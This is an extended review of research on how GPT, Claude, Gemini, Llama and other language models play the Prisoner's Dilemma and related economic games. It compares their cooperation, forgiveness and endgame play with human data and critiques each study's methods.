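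In the 2025 paper, the control group played much like the cooperative group. Phelps and Russell suggest that conditional cooperation may be the default for GPT models. *Nicer than Humans* provides similar evidence. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each played 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random, and they favoured cooperation only when the opponent rarely defected. Random opponents do not react to the player, so defecting would have earned more in every round.

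The preprint's control players make it hard to identify a single default behaviour for GPT-3.5. As a "participant in a psychology experiment", the model cooperated about 60 percentage points more with a constant cooperator than with a constant defector. As "a helpful assistant", it cooperated 15 points less with the cooperator than with the defector. Neither phrase mentions generosity or selfishness, but switching between them reversed which partner the model cooperated with more. Even the players given no description were told to act consistently with "the role outlined earlier", although no role had been outlined. Researchers can also make a model more generous by changing its internal activations instead of its prompt, but the result would still partly reflect what they chose to change.

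## One-shot play without an assigned character, compared with people

Phelps and Russell compared assigned characters with one another. Three early studies, all run in 2023, gave the model no character and compared its choices with people's. Two used one-shot games, so cooperation in them cannot be an attempt to build a reputation. The third included a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma, but its main comparison with people uses only the first round.

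### GPT-3.5 in the dilemma and the dictator game

*Playing games with GPT* (Brookins and DeBacker, 2024) reports how GPT-3.5 played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the dictator game in June 2023. The model cooperated about 65% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 37% for people in laboratory experiments. In the dictator game, it favoured fair splits more than people did.

GPT-3.5 tended to give away half of its money, which Brookins and DeBacker interpreted as fairness. But a model might also give half because it is an obvious number to choose, and the standard game can't separate these two explanations. Dodivers and Rafai, in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, therefore repeated the game with a factor that multiplies whatever the model gives. If the model has 100 dollars and the factor is three, a player who wants equal payoffs should give 25 dollars, which leaves both players with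 75. A player who wants the largest total should give everything. A player who simply favours the number 50 would give 50 dollars, keeping 50 and leaving the other person with 150.

### Expectations and preferences

A player may cooperate because it expects the partner to cooperate, or because it cares about what the partner earns. Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding GPT's hidden “rationality” of cooperation*, separated these motives with a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's choice before responding. Mutual cooperation earns each player 30 points and mutual defection earns each 10. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator 5.

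Bauer and colleagues ran a prompt 200 times each on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompt called the choices A and B, set no goal and described the model's partner as human, though no person actually played against it. In each run, they asked the model for five answers: its choice as first player, its response to cooperation, its response to defection, and its estimates of how often a human would cooperate after each possible first move. The human figures come from a 2020 experiment with the same game.

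| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first player | 24% | 88% | 57% |
| Cooperates after the other cooperates | 65% | 93% | 47% |
| Cooperates after the other defects | 70% | 69% | 16% |
| Expected cooperation after cooperating first | 59% | 65% | 49% |
| Expected cooperation after defecting first | 69% | 59% | 20% |

The second player already knows what the first has done, so its response reveals its preferences without any guesswork about the partner. Bauer and colleagues described those preferences with a formula by Charness and Rabin, whose games Horton had also used:

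Utility = (1 − w) × own points + w × the other player's points

The weight w can differ depending on whether the second player is ahead or behind. If the first player cooperates, cooperating gives both players 30 points, for a utility of 30. Defecting gives the second player 50 and the first player 5, for a utility of 50 − 45w, so cooperating is at least as good when w is 4/9 or more. If the first player defects, cooperating gives the second player 5 and the first player 50, for a utility of 5 + 45w. Defecting gives both players 10, for a utility of 10, so cooperating is at least as good when w is 1/9 or more.

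The two responses therefore limit the possible values of the two weights. Bauer and colleagues then combined those weights with the model's stated expectations and checked whether its choice as first player gave the highest expected utility.

On average, GPT-4 expected its partner to cooperate 65% of the time if GPT-4 cooperated first and 59% of the time if it defected first. If those expectations were right, cooperating would earn GPT-4 about 21 points (0.65 × 30 + 0.35 × 5) and defecting would earn it about 34 (0.59 × 50 + 0.41 × 10). Optimism about people alone therefore can't explain why it cooperated 88% of the time. Concern for the partner could help explain it, because the two players together would earn about 58 points if GPT-4 cooperated and 41 if it defected.

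Inequity aversion doesn't explain this concern well. When the other player had defected, GPT-4 could defect too, which gave both players 10, or cooperate, which gave itself 5 and the other player 50. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion, defecting is always the better choice here, but GPT-4 cooperated in more than two-thirds of runs. A player who wanted the largest combined payoff would cooperate every time.

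Pure self-interest fitted 0.5% of GPT-3.5's runs and 2.5% of GPT-4's, compared with 26% of people. The formula with concern for the partner fitted 84.5% of GPT-3.5's runs, 97% of GPT-4's and 79% of people. Bauer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 pursues its goals more rationally than people do. But they fitted the weights separately to each combination of choices, which makes the formula very flexible. It also fitted 72.5% of randomly generated answers, only 12 percentage points less than for GPT-3.5.

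Another weakness is that each model wrote its estimates after its choices, in the same reply, so it may have produced estimates that suited those choices. GPT-4 cooperated more often when it estimated that cooperation was more likely to be returned. GPT-3.5's choices had no significant relationship with its estimates. It also estimated that people would cooperate more after a defection than after cooperation. That pattern resembles its play in Guo's experiment, where it cooperated most after mutual defection.

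GPT-3.5 cooperated 24% of the time as first player in Bauer and colleagues' experiment and about 65% of the time in Brookins and DeBacker's, although both teams ran it in the same month. The games and prompts differed, so neither figure is a general cooperation rate for the model.

### A Turing test for choices

In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played six games, including the Ultimatum Game and a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with data from 88,595 people. These were mostly college and high school students who had used an online platform for classroom experiments. The chatbots received the same instructions as the people and played each role 30 times, in separate sessions.

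In the first round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in 91.7% of sessions and GPT-3.5 in 76.7%, compared with 45.1% of people. As proposer in the Ultimatum Game, GPT-4 always offered half. As responder, it had to state the smallest share of $100 it would accept. Its most common answer was $1, which fewer than a fifth of people would accept. Its second most common answer was around $50, close to the most common human answer.

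Mei and colleagues adapted Turing's imitation game, replacing the human judge with a calculation. They drew one choice at random from the chatbot's answers and one from the human answers. Whichever choice was more common among people counted as more human. If both were equally common, usually because they were the same choice, they tied. A chatbot passed if it did at least as well as a randomly chosen person would.

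In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 54.9% of people defected in round one, so defection counts as the more human choice. GPT-4 wins this comparison only when it defects and the person cooperates, which happens 0.083 × 0.451 = 3.8% of the time. It loses when it cooperates and the person defects, which happens 0.917 × 0.549 = 50.3% of the time. The remaining 45.9% are ties.

| Player compared with a random person | Wins | Ties | Losses |
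|---|---|---|---|
| Another person, all games | 39.5% | 21.1% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4, all games | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5, all games | 30.0% | 24.7% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4, Prisoner's Dilemma | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4, Ultimatum Game proposer | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% |

GPT-4 therefore passed the test on average, although it did badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and GPT-3.5 failed. GPT-4 never lost as proposer in the Ultimatum Game because it offered an equal split, which was also the most common human offer.

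Mei and colleagues also asked which goal would best predict the chatbots' choices, assuming their partners were people. Across all the games together, giving equal weight to their own payoff and the partner's fitted both chatbots best, but in the Ultimatum Game pure self-interest fitted best. GPT-4's equal offers could therefore be self-interested, since a low offer risks rejection, but it also split the money equally in the Dictator Game, where a selfish player would give nothing.

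### Matching an average and matching a spread

The test favours a player who always makes the most common human choice over one who cooperates as often as people do. Against the people in this sample, a program that defected in every game would win 45.1% of comparisons, tie 54.9% and never lose. A program that cooperated 45.1% of the time, the same rate as people, would win 24.8% and lose 24.8%.

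Mei and colleagues acknowledge that an interrogator who knew how the chatbot usually played could identify it by its narrow range of answers. A narrow range can still be humanlike, since one person asked the same question 30 times might also keep giving the same answer. But it becomes a problem when researchers use many runs of a model to stand in for many people.

Averages can hide the same problem. Suppose half of a group offers 30 dollars in the Ultimatum Game and the other half offers 50. A model that always offers 40 matches the group's average, but nobody in the group offered 40. A researcher using the model to study how often responders face low offers would find no offers of 30 dollars.

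The follow-up study *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that a model can pass a Turing test without resembling a population of people. It collected 50 answers per game from models made by five companies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 cooperated every time, GPT-4o 94% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 60%. Llama had the best overall result in the Turing test, winning 46.4% of comparisons.

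Xie and colleagues then measured the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and people's. This is roughly how far the answers in one distribution must move, on average, to match the other. If everyone in one group offers 40 dollars and everyone in another offers 50, the distance is 10. Across the games, the five main models' distances from people ranged from 20.5 to 24.0. The distance between Llama and Mistral was only 4.5.

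Of the versions that Xie and colleagues tested, a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 came closest to the human distribution, probably because its answers were relatively varied. GPT-3.5 had failed the Turing test in the original study. Varied answers lower a model's score on that test because they include choices that few people make, but a realistic population includes some of those choices too.

### Newer models defect

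By 2026, most models did the opposite in the one-shot dilemma. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, August 2026) tested nine models. The payoffs had the same proportions as Guo's: 2 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defected, 3 for the defector and 0 for the other. The prompt told each model to maximize its own points. Each model answered ten times in each condition, reasoning in writing before giving a probability for each choice.

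Eight of the nine models defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest, mixed the two choices. People cooperated 37%, 45% and 57% of the time in the three earlier comparisons, so the newer models' cooperation rates are roughly as far below people's as GPT-4's was above. The newer models would still do very well in Mei and colleagues' Turing test, because defection was the most common human choice in that sample.

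The prompt may account for part of this change. Bauer and colleagues deliberately set no goal, whereas an instruction to maximize points favours defection. An earlier version of GPT-4o cooperated 94% of the time in a study by Xie and colleagues, but that figure comes from the first of several rounds. However, all nine models received the same instruction in 2026, and only GPT-4o kept cooperating regularly, so the models must also differ. Kundu and colleagues chose models partly for their cost, and three of the nine were small versions from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the results may not hold for those companies' most capable models.

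### When the other player is similar

Kundu and colleagues then added a figure to the prompt, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, for how similarly the two players reason and reach conclusions about the same problem. They also stated that both players could see this information and that each was still trying to maximize its own points. They invented the figure in this part of the study, so it did not describe a real partner.

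Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5) always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-4o's cooperation rose slowly as similarity increased.

A calculation that appears in several models' written reasoning helps to explain the switch. Let s be the probability that the other player copies your choice. Otherwise, the other player decides independently and cooperates with probability p. Your average earnings are then:

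- 2s + (1 − s) × 2p if you cooperate
- s + (1 − s) × (1 + 2p) if you defect

Cooperating earns 2s − 1 points more than defecting, where s is the similarity, so cooperating is better whenever s is above 50%, whatever the value of p. At 60% similarity, the advantage is 0.2 points. The experiment varied similarity in steps of ten percentage points, so 60% was the lowest value above the threshold that it could have tested.

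The 75% threshold for the two copies of GPT-4 discussed earlier was calculated from the total probability that both players make the same choice, assuming that they otherwise make opposite choices. A model that interpreted "60% similar" in that way should keep defecting until the figure reached 80%. Some differences between models may therefore come from how they interpret the ambiguous word "similar".

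This kind of reasoning belongs to evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, the opposing view mentioned earlier, you should defect however similar the other player is to you, even against a copy of yourself.

GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout, as causal decision theory recommends. In one answer at 100% similarity, it compared the payoffs, found that defection was dominant and concluded that a player who reasoned the same way would defect too. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate rose to 70% at 80% similarity, then fell to zero as similarity increased further. At 100%, its reasoning was much like GPT-5.4 mini's. Claude seems to have assumed that a very similar partner was certain to notice that defection was dominant.

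More reasoning made the switch from defection to cooperation sharper in Gemini 3 Flash, the only model that Kundu and colleagues tested at several levels of reasoning effort. At low effort, its cooperation rose gradually over several levels of similarity. At high effort, it switched abruptly around 50%, in line with the calculation. The extra reasoning brought the model's choices closer to one theory without making it generally more selfish or more generous.

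Changing the payoffs gives better evidence that some models were calculating. Kundu and colleagues made a partner's cooperation more valuable without changing what a player gives up by cooperating. This lowered the similarity at which cooperating becomes the better choice from 50% to about 20% in one version and 10% in another. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost always once similarity reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. A model that only associated high percentages with cooperation would not be expected to switch at a lower percentage when the payoffs changed.

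Other results suggest that the word "similar" also had an effect of its own:

- Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but said that it was unavailable.
- Gemini and Claude responded to high scores even when the prompt said that the scores came from random coin tosses or die rolls.
- When the prompt described the same information as a percentage of difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude always defected.

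Kundu and colleagues had another model sort the written reasons into categories. By its classification, the reasons focused on the model's own points at every level of similarity and rarely mentioned the players' combined payoff. If those reasons are accurate, the 2026 models cooperated because they expected to earn more. By contrast, GPT-4 cooperated in the sequential dilemma even though its own estimates implied that defecting would earn more.

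### Do any models still match people?

Some models can still reproduce people's average choices fairly well. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) compared three small open models with more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona, who had played one-shot games with random partners. The models played each game 20 times, with neutral labels and no persona.

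In all 121 games, each player earned 10 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector earned 5 to 15 points and the cooperator 0 to 10, depending on the game. Some of the games are Prisoner's Dilemmas, while in others cooperation is the dominant strategy. The table compares cooperation rates across all 121 games.

| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Correlation with Nash equilibrium |
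|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Llama and Qwen are similar in size and age, but Llama's choices predicted the human pattern better than Nash equilibrium did, while Qwen played much closer to equilibrium than to people.

Llama's match with human play depended on how the researchers obtained its answers. When it had to reply with one letter, its cooperation looked almost random. Its answers matched the human pattern after Cera Palatsi and colleagues guided it through several reasoning steps and used Qwen to discard answers with mathematical or logical errors. They had also repeatedly revised the instructions to correct misunderstandings, such as treating every game as a contest. The correlation of 0.89 therefore applies to Llama with this whole procedure, and the same model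 might play much less like people when given an ordinary prompt.

Only 25 of the 121 games were clearly Prisoner's Dilemmas, so a model could also get a high correlation largely by recognizing when cooperation pays. The match is also only between averages, which can hide differences in how individuals play. The researchers who ran the human experiment sorted players into types, including 17% who always cooperated and 12% with no consistent strategy. The remaining types followed rules that lead to defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the inconsistent players cooperated half the time, overall cooperation would be about 23%, most of it from people who always cooperate. A model that cooperated at random in 23% of its runs would match that average without simulating any such people. Cera Palatsi and colleagues aimed only to reproduce the averages and ran each game separately, so their simulation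 has no individual players who could be followed from one game to the next.

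## Ten rounds with neutral labels: Akata and colleagues, and the 2026 comparisons

Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested whether language models punish or forgive a defection, which players can't do in a one-shot game. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, a May 2023 preprint published in a journal in 2025, they had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with no persona and with neutral names for the choices. GPT-4 began by cooperating but never cooperated again after its partner defected once.

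### The design

The prompt tells the model that it will play ten rounds with the same player and can choose Option J or Option F in each. Four sentences give the payoffs. Mutual cooperation earns each player 8 points and mutual defection earns each 5. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. From round two, the prompt also lists the choices and points of every earlier round.

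Guo gave GPT-4 a persona and a goal, and let it write a reason for its choice. Akata and colleagues' basic prompt set no goal, and the model answered with one letter at temperature 0. The temptation to defect in their game, measured as in the first section, was (10 − 8) / (8 − 5), or about 0.67, compared with 1 in Guo's.

Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002), Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. They left out several smaller open models that chose the option presented first more than 95% of the time. The five models played each other and three simple programs. One program always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected in round one and then cooperated for nine rounds.

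### Tit-for-tat or grim trigger?

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger make the same moves against a partner that always cooperates or always defects. Against the program that defects once, they differ from round three, when tit-for-tat returns to cooperation and grim trigger keeps defecting.

| Player's rule | Points in round 1 | Round 2 | Rounds 3 to 10 | Player's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
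| Always cooperates | 0 | 8 | 64 | 72 | 82 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 10 | 64 | 74 | 74 |
| Grim trigger | 0 | 10 | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Always defects | 5 | 10 | 80 | 95 | 5 |

GPT-4 scored 90 points and its partner 10, the same scores grim trigger would have produced. Its other results also fit that strategy. It never defected against the constant cooperator and defected in nine of ten rounds against the constant defector.

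Text-davinci-003 and its partner scored 74 each, the same scores tit-for-tat would have produced, but the model did not generally play tit-for-tat. It defected in nine of ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated, and cooperated in six of ten against one that always defected. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 cooperated in every round with every partner.

Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 "particularly unforgiving and selfish". "Unforgiving" fits better than "selfish", because GPT-4 earned 80 points against a partner that always cooperated, when it could have earned 100 by always defecting. It couldn't have known in advance that this partner would never retaliate, but it cooperated even in round ten, when retaliation was impossible and defecting would have earned it 2 more points.

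The test also makes forgiveness look worse than it often is. The program keeps cooperating whatever happens, so a player who forgives it only loses points. Suppose instead that the partner plays tit-for-tat and defects in round one by mistake. Grim trigger then earns 0, then 10, then 5 in each of the last eight rounds, or 50 in total. Tit-for-tat also earns 50, because the two players take turns defecting. A player who ignores the mistake and keeps cooperating earns 72.

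Guo's GPT-4 players faced a similar choice whenever they had defected and their partner had cooperated. In those cases, players with a fair persona cooperated 75% of the time and those with a selfish persona 10%. Judging by its standard error, the 75% figure is based on only about 36 cases. It suggests that GPT-4 could return to cooperation when given a fair persona, although the prompts also differed in several other ways.

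### New labels, a known plan and possible mistakes

Akata and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's refusal to forgive depended on the prompt. They changed the order of the options, used three pairs of letters, and gave the payoffs in points, dollars or coins. In seven of the nine combinations of letters and units, both players cooperated in at most one of the ten rounds. Both exceptions used coins. They also tried two cover stories, explicit goals, longer games and payoffs described in words. They conclude that no particular feature of the prompt caused the behaviour. That is fair as a general description, but the exceptions show that changing the payoff unit could sometimes matter.

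GPT-4 might not have recognized that its partner would cooperate again, so another version of the prompt said that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, which is the best possible reply and earns 95 points. It could evidently use the partner's plan when the prompt described it. However, the prompt also warned of a defection, so GPT-4 may have been retaliating in advance. Telling it that its partner would always cooperate would have distinguished between these explanations.

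In a third version, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, and GPT-4 started to cooperate again after the defection. They took the idea from an experiment in which people forgave more when they knew that a defection might be an accident. If GPT-4 had kept defecting only because this partner was easy to exploit, the added sentence should not have changed its play, since the partner was still as easy to exploit. The result fits better with a player that punishes intentional defections. It also fits a model that treats the sentence as a hint to forgive, much as GPT-3.5 may have treated Guo's sentence about defection as advice.

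### Newer models after a defection

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, measured this kind of forgiveness directly. They described a single previous round to each model and asked for its next move, 50 times for every possible previous round. The choices were named L and R, and the models were not allowed to explain their answers. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points, and mutual defection earned each player 1. When only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0.

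| Model | Cooperates after only the partner defected | Cooperates after only the model defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, so we can work out from the table how they would treat a partner that defected once. Claude Sonnet 4 would defect in round two and cooperate again from round three, like tit-for-tat. GPT-4o would never cooperate again, like grim trigger and the original GPT-4. GPT-5 would have a 54% chance of resuming cooperation in each round, and so about a 90% chance of resuming it by round five. Language models thus have no general tendency to forgive or to hold a grudge.

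The prompt showed only one past round, so when a model had just defected on a cooperator, nothing in the prompt showed whether it had been retaliating or had defected unprovoked. More history can make a model less forgiving. When Pal and colleagues showed two past rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had defected while it cooperated in the round before that.

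### Predicting a partner's move and acting on it

GPT-4's other weakness appeared in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. If both choose one option, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose the other, the first gets 7 and the second gets 10. If they choose differently, both get nothing. People who play this game repeatedly often learn to take turns.

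Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its preferred option in all ten rounds, so the players matched in only five and GPT-4 earned 50 points. If it had alternated too, it would have earned 85 points, from five rounds at 10 points and five at 7.

Two further tests showed that GPT-4 could recognize the pattern. In one, it predicted the program's next move while playing, and its predictions were right from round five onwards. In the other, it read the record of the same game as an outside observer and predicted correctly from round three. GPT-4 could therefore predict the program's move and still ignore the prediction when choosing its own.

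The researchers then had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 began to alternate in round five. It matched its partner in eight of ten rounds and earned 71 points, 21 more than before.

A likely reason is that a one-letter answer leaves no room to write down a prediction and use it. A poor move in any experiment with one-letter answers therefore does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the knowledge to make a better one. Akata and colleagues ran the prediction tests only in the Battle of the Sexes, so the tests do not show what GPT-4 expected from the partner that defected once in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

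### GPT-4 against 195 people

Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds of each game against GPT-4. About half of the experiment used the basic prompt, and in the rest GPT-4 predicted the other player's move before choosing its own. Participants knew that the other player could be a person or a program, and after each game they guessed which it was. They earned one cent for every point.

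In the Battle of the Sexes, people scored about 0.74 points more per round against the version that predicted first, and the two players chose the same option more often. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two versions cooperated at slightly different rates, and mutual cooperation was more common when GPT-4 predicted first, but people's scores did not differ significantly. People were also more likely to think the version that predicted first was human.

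The experiment shows that asking GPT-4 for a prediction changes how it interacts with people. Because nobody played against another person, it doesn't show whether either version treated people as a human partner would have.

### Twenty-five models in the same format

In April 2026, Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* applied the same prompt structure to 25 models from seven companies. The prompts again used neutral letters and included a full history and the total number of rounds. Unlike Akata's models, these could write out their reasoning, and they played at temperature 1.

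Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates combine ten games, four of which are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The others include games where several players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. The table shows six of the models, with their cooperation rates in rounds one, nine and ten of the same set of games.

| Model | Overall cooperation | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
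|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

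The partners varied between models. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played both each other and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The nine most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the fixed strategies, facing each one once in each game. Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the previous rounds, compared with 31% for GPT-5 Nano's partners.

The middle columns allow a rough correction. If 31% of Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in the previous round, its rates imply that it would have cooperated about 0.31 × 92.8 + 0.69 × 4.5 = 32% of the time. That is much less than 71.5%, but still far above the rate for GPT-5 Nano, which hardly ever cooperated with anyone. The correction is imperfect because a model that defects causes some of its partners' defections.

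The same problem affects comparisons between one company's models. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's more capable models are more cooperative, because Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time and the four larger Claude models about 70%. But Haiku's partners had cooperated only half the time. Based on its rates, Haiku would have cooperated about 51% of the time with partners as cooperative as those of Claude Opus 4.6, so different partners could account for more than a third of the gap.

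Affonso also describes the Claude models as close to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models as "grudge-holders" close to grim trigger, mainly because the Gemini models cooperated less often after a defection. This measure cannot distinguish the two strategies, because both always defect right after the partner defects. They differ only after the partner has returned to cooperation, and Affonso's rates do not separate those rounds from the rest.

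A tit-for-tat player that always defected in round ten would cooperate after about 89% of its partner's cooperative moves and after none of the defections. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after 83.6% and 0.3% respectively, so it may have been playing something close to tit-for-tat until the last round. GPT-4.1 also meets Affonso's stated conditions for a grudge-holder, although the paper puts it in the other group.

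The results for Llama 3.3 70B show how much these profiles depend on the procedure. In Affonso's games, it cooperated 14.3% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22.2% after its partner defected. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, the same model cooperated every time after mutual cooperation. The two studies differed in their labels, the games they included, the history they showed and whether the model could write out its reasoning, and any of these may explain the different results.

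### The last round

Akata and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round, or when the prompt gave different probabilities that the game would continue. They suggest that GPT-4 may be unable to do backward induction and long-term planning because it learned by predicting the next piece of text.

Defecting in the last round is only the first step of backward induction, and a model can take it without working back to the earlier rounds.

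Pal and colleagues found this in GPT-5. They told their five models that the game would last exactly ten rounds and had them play one another. In all of its games, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. The other four models cooperated in every round, and so gave up 2 points they could have had without risk of retaliation. When the prompt said "at least" ten rounds instead, all five models cooperated throughout.

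Affonso found three kinds of endgame play:

- Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated more than half the time in round ten.
- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in about half of its games in round nine and in none in round ten.
- GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash defected nearly all the time from the start.

Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have played the last round like any other. Its 57% cooperation rate in round ten includes games against the many fixed strategies that had been defecting, and it rarely cooperated with those. If 59% of its partners had cooperated in round nine, its usual responses would produce a rate of 57% in round ten.

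Akata and colleagues interpreted the same behaviour in GPT-4 as a possible failure of planning. Affonso suggests instead that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, based partly on their written reasoning, which mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten, but acknowledges that they may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction. The choices alone fit both explanations. Asking the model before its last move which choice earns more points would help distinguish them. A model that answered correctly and still cooperated would be more likely to value cooperation than one that answered wrongly.

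Gemini 3 Pro's sudden switch looks more strategic. Against tit-for-tat in the standard version of Affonso's dilemma, defecting only in round ten earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout and 14 for defecting throughout. Affonso compares the pattern to the reputation building that Kreps and colleagues described. The model's written reasoning also shifted from words such as "trust" to ones such as "defect".

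GPT-5 Nano defected in every round, as full backward induction predicts, but a model that treated each round as a one-shot game would do the same. Removing the known ending is one way to distinguish these explanations. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared games of fixed length with games in which each round led to another with a stated probability. An open model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the ending was uncertain, but showed no sign of reasoning backward from the last round when it was known. The paper attributes this to a learned association between the type of game and a strategy. Smaller models played both types of game the same way.

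Pal and colleagues also varied the chance that the game would end after each round, from 1% to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 cooperated less as the chance rose, at least after some outcomes, while Claude Sonnet 4 played the same way regardless. So some newer models, though far from all, take the length of the game into account, which GPT-4 did not do.

### From one generation to the next

Cooperation changed greatly between successive models from the same company, falling at OpenAI and rising at Google. Among OpenAI's Mini models in Affonso's study, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Among the smaller Nano models, it fell from 15.1% in GPT-4.1 Nano to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% in Gemini 3.

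Cooperation fell about eightfold from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. Affonso describes a 33-fold fall for OpenAI, but that figure compares a Mini model with a Nano one. Defection less than doubled between the two Mini models, from about 50% to 94%, although Affonso warns that a company upgrading from one to the other would find that the new model defects 33 times as often.

The trends do not hold for every model either. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro. A result from one model is a poor guide to its successor, even when their names are similar. Affonso attributes the differences mainly to how each company trains its models, but did not test this.

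### Fixed and changing partners

Researchers can also test whether cooperation is strategic by changing the partner each round instead of changing how the game ends, because a reputation is worth much less with a stranger who will be gone in the next one.

Raina Gao and Tristan Raffo made this comparison in October 2026 in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*. Their human data came from a 2022 experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, in which people played 100 rounds with either the same partner or changing partners. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. The second figure is close to the rate Andreoni and Miller found when subjects met someone new in every round.

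Gao and Raffo gave the same game to five small open models, with the choices named blue and yellow. Most of the models did not make the human distinction:

- Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round in both conditions.
- Falcon 7B cooperated more than 87% of the time in both.
- Gemma 7B cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with changing ones.
- Llama 3.1 8B cooperated somewhat more with changing partners.
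- Phi Mini cooperated 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing ones, the reverse of the human pattern.

Phi Mini's overall rate with changing partners was the closest to people's, but its rate had changed in the opposite direction from theirs between conditions. Comparing averages in that condition alone would not have shown this.

The models' high cooperation also led to high scores. Two copies of Qwen earned the 300 points available from 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, while people averaged 212 with fixed partners and 157 with changing ones. But a model that always cooperates scores this high only when its partner does the same, and it would score nothing against a constant defector.

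Gao and Raffo ran each model once per condition, while the human figures come from more than 90 people in each, so Gemma's five-point drop could easily be chance. They also partly simulated the changing partners. They told one copy of the model that its opponent would change, removed the history of play with that opponent, and paired it with a copy that had no memory. Phi Mini may have cooperated more because it no longer had a record of past defections, rather than because it misunderstood what a changing partner means.

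## Changing the wording and the stakes

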